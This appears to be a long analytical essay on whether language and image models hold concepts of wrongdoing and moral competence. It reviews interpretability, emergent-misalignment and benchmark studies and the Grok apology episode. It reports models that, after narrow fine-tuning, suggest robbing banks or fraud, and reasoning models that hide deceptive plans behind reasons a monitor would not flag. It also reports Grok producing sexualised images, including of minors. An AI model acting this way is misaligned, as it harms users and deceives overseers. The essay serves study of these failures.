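Five separate directions don't show whether a model also has a single notion of wrongdoing that covers them all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that traced the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, provides some evidence on this. The researchers built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million features so that they could follow which features activated which. In one example, they asked for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will write an advertisement for either product alone, but it refuses this request because mixing the two releases a toxic gas, a danger that no single word in the request indicates.

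The researchers found features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, mostly when a user makes the request in a conversation with the assistant. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, feed into these general features, which then activate others that lead to a refusal. The features for particular dangers respond mostly to the kind of ordinary text that base models learn from. When the researchers looked for features using only such text, they found very few related to refusal. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms by predicting text, and that post-training then connects them to a general category.

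An experiment on Claude supports the link between its features for particular harms and its features for harmful requests in general. In one conversation, Claude had written the word "bomb" while its features for harmful requests were only weakly active. When the researchers turned up a feature for making a bomb, the features for harmful requests became more active. The researchers acknowledge that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the substitute model they analyze is an imperfect copy of the original.

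This is good evidence that at least one commercial model groups very different harms together. But the group may not correspond to wrongdoing. Someone who mixes cleaning products may be careless or ignorant rather than wicked, yet the model refuses that request as it would refuse a request for help with a crime. Such requests are alike in that Anthropic trained the model to decline them. A notion of wrongdoing should also apply to things that people have already done and are not asking for help with, such as a theft in a novel, so features that respond mainly to users' requests are poor candidates for it.

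Orgad and colleagues found that models rely on shared weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers. They looked for the weights that contributed most to harmful answers but little to ordinary tasks. Setting just 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers. The weights they identified from malware also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for two different harms overlapped substantially but had almost no overlap with those for answering trivia questions.

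These weights were much easier to separate from the rest of the model after post-training. In one family of models, whose developers had published a copy from each training stage, the separation appeared gradually, mostly after the stage that trains a model on people's preferences. This agrees with Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that post-training creates the general category, but the category could still be just "things I was trained to refuse". When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights, the models also refused harmless questions about money more often, as we would expect if the weights belong to topics near the boundary of refusal.

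### From insecure code to malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that seems to point to a general notion of wrongdoing in models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

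As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains, the effect did not appear in the control experiments, where the researchers trained models on secure code or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on supplying that code to people who presumably wanted code that worked.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer in one subject, and asked each copy 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control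 people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on wrong answers in any subject caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user needed cash quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on text from GPT-4o's original training data because they expected the relevant features to form during that training. They compared each feature's activity before and after the fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 with the largest average increase, and steered the model with each. Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the most effective responded to toxic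 characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed them. The feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined.

Misalignment was also easy to reverse. After the training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it completely.

### What could have spread

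On the most ambitious reading, the model has a general concept of bad conduct. The argument is that selling someone insecure code and advising someone to rob a bank have little in common except that both are wrong, so a model that is trained to do the first and then does the second must represent what they share. Soligo and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), found that a general change towards bad behaviour fitted the training data better than a change confined to one subject, and was more stable. This offers a reason why training would produce the general change. If a model already has a state for bad conduct, strengthening it is enough to make the code insecure, whereas confining the change to code also requires a mechanism that checks whether the question is about code.

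Orgad and colleagues report that removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced misalignment in other subjects, while the model still learned the bad behaviour it was trained on. In most cases, weights identified from one subject also worked for another. So something general seems to spread between subjects, but it need not be a concept of wrongdoing.

A model's general notion of wrongdoing could be a type of character it has learned from text. Fiction and online writing contain many villains, and a model that predicts such text has to learn what villains typically do. Fine-tuning on bad advice might then make the model write as a villain would. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI interpret the features they found this way, and they also have evidence from a reasoning model. When they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, it sometimes adopted a persona described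 in its written reasoning as a "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and people who set out to do harm.

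The character reading and the concept reading are partly compatible. To play a villain on any subject, a model has to know what would count as bad behaviour in medicine, in banking and at home. But it could draw on separate knowledge of each, connected only by the sort of person who behaves that way. Similarly, a person can write a convincing villain by remembering other villains, without thinking about what makes their actions wrong.

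Some results favour the character reading over the concept reading. Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the direction for misalignment in a model trained on such tastes with the direction in a model trained on bad medical advice, and found a cosine similarity of 0.80. A concept of wrongdoing can't easily explain this similarity, because liking bad music isn't wrong, but an inclination to play a perverse or contrary character could.

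Li and colleagues reject both readings. They argue instead that the effects of fine-tuning spread to questions that resemble the training data. They took 822 real questions that a model could answer in an evil way and, before any fine-tuning, measured how far each question's hidden state was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the answers were. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and training set. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

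They also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into lines of code, and this cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They did not find one direction that all misaligned models share. In the model Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When the model was trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from insecure code increased them to 15.3%.

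These results are hard to reconcile with a single internal switch for bad conduct that every kind of training turns on. They are weaker evidence against the idea that something meaningful spreads. The distance between a question and the training data predicts where bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead to malice instead of, say, carelessness. The correlation of −0.73 is also based on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where it was strongest. Averaging removes much of the variation between questions, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker.

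Li and colleagues' argument against the character reading is weaker still. When they instructed ordinary models to act evil, distance had almost no correlation with evilness on average (−0.08), compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the four models differed widely. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma 3 and −0.66 for Olmo 3.1, about the same as Olmo's after fine-tuning (−0.65). In Olmo, at least, instructing a model to play a villain produces the pattern that is supposed to be distinctive of fine-tuning.

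A shared style might also explain these results. Researchers produced most of the bad advice in these experiments by telling a language model to give wrong answers, and the text may carry traces of that instruction. *Follow the Gradient* mentions research in which phrasing typical of language models, or the layout of instructions and responses, seemed to matter for turning persona features into bad behaviour. The OpenAI researchers found that human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

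But style can't be the whole explanation. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the models had no bad answers to imitate, because they wrote their own answers and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. They still became misaligned, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the training drew on something the models already represented. The slightly greater effect of subtly wrong answers also counts against an explanation based on cartoonish language.

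The simplest rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* defends a version of it. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as a distinct failure. Losing the ability to refuse would explain why a model helps a user who asks how to commit fraud, but not why it would suggest fraud to someone who only asked for ways to make money.

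OpenAI's researchers tested the damage explanation with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, and these came from a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary model. Damage to refusal training can't explain that, because this version had none. But it had learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning might have damaged that.

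### How to tell the explanations apart

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers can't yet test these explanations against one another, because the studies behind them use different data and methods. A direct comparison would need training sets that separate wrongdoing from a villain's manner. One could contain advice from a courteous financial adviser who quietly cheats his clients. Another could contain honest, useful advice in a menacing tone. The explanations lead to different predictions about the model's answers on other subjects:

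| If this explanation is right | After training on the courteous cheat | After training on the menacing but honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| General concept of bad conduct | Many kinds of wrongdoing, including cruelty | No wrongdoing |
| Character type | Greed and deceit, but little cruelty | Malicious answers, because menace suggests a villain |
| Shared style or format | Bad answers mainly to similar questions | A menacing tone, but sound advice |
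| Damage to refusal | Help with harmful requests, but no unprompted wrongdoing | The same, to about the same degree |

Researchers would also have to repeat the training in more than one format, since Li and colleagues found that format alone makes a large difference.

A second experiment would test whether a model uses the same internal state to judge other people's conduct. Researchers could steer a model with the toxic persona feature, or a direction for misalignment, while it reads short reports and judges whether anyone in them acted wrongly. The reports should include quiet wrongs, such as a father who keeps his daughter home from hospital because he can't be bothered to drive her, along with versions in which he can't drive her because the road is flooded. If the state represents wrongdoing, it should be more active for the lazy father than for the stranded one, and suppressing it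 should make the model less likely to blame the lazy father. If it represents a type of villain, it should be inactive for both, because neither man talks or behaves like one.

Both experiments depend on how researchers score the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge's ratings correlated only 0.60 with human readers' ratings. The usual scores also don't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability, so a model that tells a parent to ignore a child's fever might be showing either.

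## Whether moral judgements and apologies are more than imitation

On 1 January 2026, Grok's account on X posted an apology for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. It was responding to a user's request, quoted in Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*, to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Someone else then asked for "a defiant non-apology", and the account posted a text that dismissed the image as "just pixels" and suggested that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

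Most news outlets did not mention that Grok wrote the apology at a user's request. Newsweek's headline was that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. IBTimes UK, in *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors*, called the post a formal apology and dated it to 28 December, the date of the image. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained that a user had prompted the text and that it did not come from xAI. Its reporters looked through the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Elon Musk and found no official acknowledgement. The safety team responded on 3 January, and Ars Technica reported that the team blamed users and did not apologise for what Grok had done.

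### What two opposite texts show

An apology is normally some evidence of regret, because people who feel no regret are less likely to apologise. How strong the evidence is depends on a ratio:

P(apology | regret) / P(apology | no regret)

If a woman would apologise nine times in ten when she was sorry and three times in ten when she wasn't, her apology triples the odds that she is sorry. Grok wrote a contrite statement when a user asked for one, and a defiant statement when a user asked for that instead. The requests explain both texts, so the apology was about as likely without regret as with it. It is therefore almost no evidence of regret, and the defiant text is equally weak evidence of callousness.

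None of this shows that Grok lacked the concept of an apology. A press officer could write both texts, and would need to know what an apology is to write either. Grok's apology described the incident, conceded that it broke ethical standards and perhaps the law, expressed sorrow for any harm and promised a review. The defiant version belittled the incident, criticised the people who were upset and promised nothing. Reversing an apology point by point requires some understanding of what its points are. That understanding may be shallow, since the web is full of both contrite and brash company statements that a model could use as templates. The two texts are therefore weak evidence that the model has the concept, and no evidence that it doesn't.

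The headlines about Grok's apology were wrong whether or not language models understand what they write. A press officer's letter can be her company's apology even if she feels no remorse, because the company has authorised her to speak for it. Nobody at xAI is known to have authorised Grok's text, and Ars Technica found no sign of the review promised in it.

People also expect someone who has apologised to behave differently afterwards. Techdirt quotes *Wired*'s count from the following Tuesday, when Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. This case fits a distinction that the philosopher Seth Lazar draws in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) between analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, and practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. A system could have a good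 deal of analytical competence and very little practical competence. Grok's text and pictures may also come from different networks, in which case the one that wrote the apology had no control over the one that made the images.

### Asking a model about itself

Grok's users dictated the attitude they wanted. Several experiments suggest that a model's answers are also unreliable when the question is open, such as why it judged a case as it did. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues, who planted a bias in the prompt and found that models could write reasoning that justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues found that more capable models gave less faithful accounts of their reasoning. In a third study, researchers trained reasoning models on narrow malicious behaviour. The models sometimes openly wrote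 out plans to deceive and sometimes gave harmless-sounding reasons that a monitor would not flag.

A model can wrongly describe how it reached an answer without any intent to deceive. For example, Claude 3.5 adds by combining an estimate with a separately computed last digit, but explanations of addition in its training text mostly describe carrying the one. A model can give that explanation just because it is the most common.

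A model's explanation can be wrong even when there was an internal state to explain. In Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, steering with the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers, so there was a state behind them. But the question was about the request, not about that state. A model that can judge a request may be unable to report anything about the state it used to judge it.

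To test whether a model can report its internal state, researchers have to know what that state is and keep any sign of it out of the text. They could add the harmfulness direction while a model reads a soup recipe, then ask whether the recipe could cause harm and whether anything has altered how the model is reading it. If the model answers yes to the first question and no to the second, it is using the state but can't report it. If it answers yes to both, identifies the alteration as related to harm, and reports no alteration when the researchers haven't made one, it has some access to its own workings. The model should answer before writing anything else, since otherwise it could guess the cause from oddities in its own text.

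Success would show that a report about a state can be accurate, but showing that the state was regret would require a further argument. The result would also hold only for reports made under similar conditions, which would exclude an apology written on request.

Developers have made such questions harder for outsiders to study. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, companies increasingly encrypt their models' written reasoning and show users a summary, which can misrepresent the original.

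### The facsimile problem

It is hard to tell whether a model's moral verdict, like its apology, is more than imitation. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of humans, including the *New York Times* advice columnist. In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, May, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and their colleagues argue that such results show only moral performance, which means giving morally apt answers. Moral competence means giving those answers because of the considerations that make them apt. The two are hard to distinguish from the answers alone, a difficulty that Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

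Other researchers describe the problem in slightly different ways. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* argues that a language model's design doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. Freire and colleagues contrast reasoning about a moral problem with reproducing patterns from training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises the concern that a model could imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

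Reasoning badly about morality, lacking commitment to one's conclusions, and reasoning unlike a human are different failings. A barrister who can argue either side of a case reasons well without being committed to what she argues. A model could respond to the right considerations through mechanisms that have no counterpart in a human brain. We can learn from a model's answers which facts its verdict depends on, and the definition of moral competence is based on that dependence. We can't learn from the answers alone how closely the model's process resembles human thought.

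May describes several ways to test this. Models have been trained on the standard moral test questions and commentary on them, so researchers need new questions designed to mislead a system that guesses what people want to hear. An example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, presumably because few people have written about such a case. Researchers should also repeat each question in different words and formats. In one study, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

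The most informative tests vary the facts of a case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it is part of planning a surprise party, so a competent model's verdict should change when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday.

According to Minty (2026), in *Minty's Week in AI*, Haas and colleagues also propose checking whether a model keeps to its answer when a user objects. A model that never changed its answer would pass this test, so the researchers should include both objections that merely express displeasure and objections that contain a new and relevant fact, which ought to change the answer.

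### A child-protection case with one fact changed

Suppose a school nurse notices that a seven-year-old girl has had toothache for three weeks. Dental treatment for children is free where she lives, but her father missed her appointment yesterday because he couldn't be bothered to go. The family lives in a flat above a betting shop. Researchers ask a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how worried the nurse should be about neglect, then change one fact at a time. The ratings below are invented to show what each view predicts.

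| Version | Rating if the model judges by the father's conduct | Rating if it judges by associated words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 |
| The appointment is tomorrow, the earliest he could get | 3 | 8 |
| The family lives in a large house with a garden | 9 | 5 |

The new appointment matters because it shows that the father is looking after his daughter. It changes the rating by 6 points in the first column and by 1 in the second. The house doesn't matter, since treatment is free, but it changes the rating in the second column by 4 points. Changing the house is a better test than changing the day of the week, because writing about neglect often mentions poverty, while few people associate neglect with a particular day. The change should therefore mislead a model that relies on associations but not one that judges conduct.

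The results should resemble the second column if the strong form of the recombination claim is true, and the first column if models form concepts, at least for the kinds of neglect those concepts cover. Searle's argument implies nothing about the ratings.

A model could get a single case right by luck, so researchers would need to test many cases with varied wording. They could also ask the model for its reasons and check whether it mentions the appointment only in the version where the appointment changed its rating. Better still, they could check whether the internal moral directions that Yu and colleagues studied change along with the verdict.

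A sceptic could reply that a model with the first set of ratings has merely learned a subtler pattern in how people judge parents. But if its ratings depend on the father's conduct rather than his address, even in cases nobody has written about, then the model is responding to the relevant consideration, which would be moral competence as Haas and colleagues define it. Calling the ratings imitation would then not mean that the model judges badly, although it might still not care about the girl.

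### Finding what matters without help

The toothache case makes the task easy. It contains only a few facts, and its writer chose most of them because they bear on the verdict, whereas a real nurse has to notice the toothache on a busy morning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models, and found that nearly all of them gave models the relevant facts already selected. They counted only one that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to pick out the moral details.

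The survey shows that researchers had tested little of moral competence. All but one of the papers asked for a verdict, but only 33 asked for a justification. Twenty-three tested, sometimes only indirectly, whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case, and three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. Fifty-two papers scored verdicts against a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid volunteers. A model could do well on such a test by predicting what most people would say. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes.

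Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people on five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and identifying missing information. In their first experiment they used twelve cases from published research. They showed 590 volunteers pairs of answers without saying who or what had written them, and asked which answer did each task better. From these choices they calculated a score, β, for each system, with the human answers set at 0. The scores give the chance that one system's answer beats another's:

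P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out relevant features, so its answer should beat the human one about 58% of the time. None of the models did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers used twelve new cases, removing morally loaded language and placing the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for picking out the relevant features, which means its answer should beat the human one about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model also did significantly worse than people at this task, while the other three models did about as well as people. No model was significantly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

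Several things limit what the reversal shows. The two experiments used different cases and different volunteers, so irrelevant detail wasn't the only thing that changed. For each case, the researchers chose the best of several human answers but took each model's first answer. They also had GPT-4o, one of the models they were testing, rewrite the new cases. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

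Lazar, who worked on the study, now thinks that twelve cases were too few. He and his colleagues have since generated more than 4,000 and kept the best 1,000, which cover different moral concerns and areas of life. They asked models to list the relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant detail, a chat transcript around the case, or distractions taken from another group's research. The lists remained much the same. The additions could affect a model's answers, because they badly disrupted those of a very small model with half a billion parameters.

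This is a better design, because each noisy case has a clean version to compare it with. But it measures only stability, and a model that missed the same feature both times would look as stable as one that found it. Lazar also reports that models now beat people, including philosophers, at finding the features in written cases. He allows that the test may be too easy, arguing that anyone who has summarised a real situation in a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters.

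A model that notices the right facts may still give an unstable verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model might, for instance, list the missed appointment whether or not the nurse was in tears that morning, but still rate the neglect as worse when she was.

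### Knowing the considerations and using them

Zhu and Lazar's paper is mostly about MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for judging an analysis of each dilemma, such as whether the analysis considers a particular person's interests. In *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present the collection as a way to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance, and state that AI systems don't fundamentally understand the values people project onto them. The best models' analyses met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria.

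Zhu and Lazar suspected that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written criteria and the models had written essays. They had models write criteria too, and used another model to check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' criteria.

| Model | Score of the model's essay | Philosophers' points covered by the model's own criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
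| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The researchers conclude that models know far more about moral considerations than their essays show. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

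The small models' results make the conclusion less secure. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters covered almost as many of the philosophers' points as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Perhaps even small models have extensive moral knowledge, or perhaps a long list of sensible criteria will match most of another, whoever writes it. Either way, the facsimile problem remains, because an imitator should be good at listing the considerations that people usually raise. Zhu and Lazar say that writing criteria demonstrates a model's knowledge, while writing an essay tests whether it can organise that knowledge into an argument. The small models were much worse than the larger ones at organising it.

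High-minded language is even weaker evidence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models on a scale from developmental psychology, whose top two stages are for people who appeal to general principles instead of punishment or convention. The models overwhelmingly used language from these two stages, regardless of their size or the prompt. Most people don't reason this way. In some of the models, the stated justification also didn't match the choice. The paper proposes testing models on dilemmas in which the noble-sounding answer is wrong, which would reveal whether a model has only picked up the tone.

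Lazar thinks that coherence across many judgements is now the harder test, partly because models can easily produce a justification for either side of a question. A coherent model's answers would fit together, unlike Grok's two posts. He and his colleagues tested for this with "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the one before. A ladder might run from vaccinating ten children to vaccinating ten million. They had models choose between each statement and a fixed alternative 20 times. If a model chooses vaccination 12 times out of 20 when it would protect a hundred children, it should do so at least 12 times when it would protect a thousand.

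The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model. They seemed to do better on subjects close to those covered by their safety training, although the researchers haven't yet tested whether the training explains this. If it does, a chatbot could be consistent in its judgements about child abuse, which developers train for, but inconsistent about some other wrong that they never considered. Its consistency about abuse would then be weak evidence of a general moral outlook.

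### Whether people would pass

People would fail some of these tests. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than members of the public at any of the five tasks. People's verdicts also depend on how a case is presented. They are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they don't have to push him with their own hands, and *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same effect. This may not be a mistake, since some philosophers think that using a person's body as a means makes an act worse. A test of whether irrelevant changes alter a verdict is therefore less reliable when people disagree about which changes are irrelevant.

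People don't always live by the values they profess either. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared answers to a questionnaire about abstract values with verdicts on concrete cases. People were far from consistent, with their abstract answers accounting for 17% to 38% of the variation in their verdicts. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old, were less consistent, at 1% to 10%.

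It would therefore be unfair to require a model to be perfect before accepting that it has any moral competence. May himself doubts that current systems have it, but thinks future ones might. A fair comparison would give people and models the same new cases, with the same changes of fact, and look at the size and kind of their errors. If a person rated the toothache case differently because of the family's address, she would be showing prejudice, but we would not usually conclude that she had no idea what neglect was.

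But Lazar notes that institutions and the people around us hold our inconsistency in check. A woman who posts a heartfelt apology and then a sneer about the same incident will have to explain herself to everyone who read both, and she is likely to think of that before she posts. If Grok posts an apology, however, its next user could ask it for a sneer.

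## What image models represent when they depict children

The complaint against Grok was about pictures, and people take the recombination claim most literally when it is applied to pictures. They may suppose that an image generator draws a child riding a horse by finding a photograph of a child and a photograph of a horse and joining them. A system that worked this way would need a large archive and a way to search it, but no concept of a child or a horse.

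### Copies and mosaics

A diffusion model has no archive. Training leaves it with a set of weights, which it uses to turn random noise into a picture step by step. But weights can store pictures too, and the training task would reward a network for memorising them. Suppose someone makes a noisy picture y by adding noise of typical size σ to one of the training pictures x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The best possible estimate of the original is a weighted average of all the training pictures:

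estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

The closer a training picture is to y, the greater its weight. Suppose a training set has two pictures, each a single pixel, with brightness 2 and 6. If y is 3 and σ is 2, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the estimate is 3.1. If σ is 1, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the estimate is 2.1. As the noise approaches zero, the estimate approaches 2, which is one of the training pictures, so a network that did its task perfectly would return only pictures from its training set.

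Real diffusion models produce new pictures because they fall short of this ideal. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how this happens in one simple type. A convolutional network estimates the noise at each point from a small area around it, and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli showed that these two restrictions lead to a "patch mosaic", in which each small area resembles a patch of some training picture, but neighbouring areas may resemble patches of different ones. Their formulas predicted what trained networks would draw with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match) on four standard image collections.

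The collage account is nearly right for these networks. It is less accurate for networks that use attention, as popular image generators do. Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. Kamb and Ganguli give a figure for only one collection, where the median r² for networks with attention was about 0.77. They suggest that attention helps turn a mosaic of patches into a coherent object.

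### Drawing a combination for the first time

Researchers have to know everything in a model's training data to find out whether it can draw something absent from that data. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They trained a diffusion model on four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The model learned to draw small blue triangles, although the training data contained no blue triangles and no small triangles.

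The model learned this late and rather suddenly. After four passes through the data, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but for some time it made nearly everything red, the more common colour. By about the twentieth pass, it could draw blue objects that differed from a training combination in one attribute. Around the fortieth, it began to draw small blue triangles, which differ from every training combination in at least two attributes.

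The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. With 0.95 for shape and size but 0.1 for colour, the score is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once colour also reaches 0.95, the score jumps to 0.86. An average of the three would have risen more smoothly, but a small red triangle is simply the wrong picture. Okawa and colleagues generalise this with a toy model. If each of n abilities has a probability p of arriving at each step, the probability that all of them have arrived by step t is:

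P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the model has a 64% chance of having acquired a given ability by step 20, but only a 26% chance of having acquired all of three given abilities. By step 60, the chances are 95% and 87%. An ability that depends on several others can seem to appear suddenly, although the model has been acquiring its parts all along.

Okawa and colleagues' model learned to vary shape, size and colour separately, so it could generate a small blue triangle. It could not have done this by pasting stored pictures, because its training images contained no small blue triangles. Combining learned attributes in this way doesn't count against having concepts, even if a sceptic calls it recombination, because a person who imagines a purple cow does the same.

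The model didn't always separate the attributes. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training data were blue triangles. When the researchers asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, and further training on some of the missing combinations did not correct the error. The model had learned to associate "small" with "triangle". In the same way, a model whose pictures of children were nearly all taken in playgrounds might treat swings as part of what a child looks like.

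Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, examined what prevents such mistakes. When they trained models on coloured shapes, accuracy on unseen pairings of shape and colour rose from near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours to 100% when it had appeared in six or more. Adding more pictures of the same pairings did not consistently improve accuracy.

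The models were much worse at going beyond the range of their training data. After training on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, they drew circles of up to 24 pixels fairly reliably but failed at 27 and above. A model trained on images of two to seven objects drew one to three when asked for none. Someone who has the concept of size can draw a bigger circle than any they have seen, so these models had at best a limited grasp of it. But they did more than retrieve the nearest example, because at every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, their circles were closer to the requested size than any training circle was.

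Some evidence suggests that these results extend beyond simple shapes. Okawa and colleagues partly repeated theirs with photographs of faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) used the same three attributes and found that models handled new combinations better when they were trained on continuous values, as diffusion models are, instead of choosing from a fixed set of codes. Models also did better when training gave them complete information about the attributes. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) concludes that diffusion models contain "reusable concept prototypes", though its tests, like the others, involved new combinations of known attributes. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large commercial generators.

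### Depth inside a flat picture

A model could combine attributes while knowing only what surfaces look like. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for knowledge beyond this in a widely used image generator. Its developers had trained it on flat pictures without distance information, yet it drew scenes with convincing depth.

Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on the generator's hidden states to predict which parts of a picture belonged to the main object and how far away each part was. Generated scenes have no real distances, so the correct answers came from other vision programs. The researchers measured how well two outlines of an object matched with the Dice coefficient:

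Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of outline A + area of outline B)

If both outlines cover 100 squares and share 85 of them, the coefficient is 170/200, or 0.85. The probes also averaged 0.85 on new pictures. On a copy of the network with random weights, the best score was 0.30, so the probes were detecting something the generator had learned in training. The probes could outline the main object by the second of fifteen steps, when the picture still looked like noise and a specialised object detector found nothing in it.

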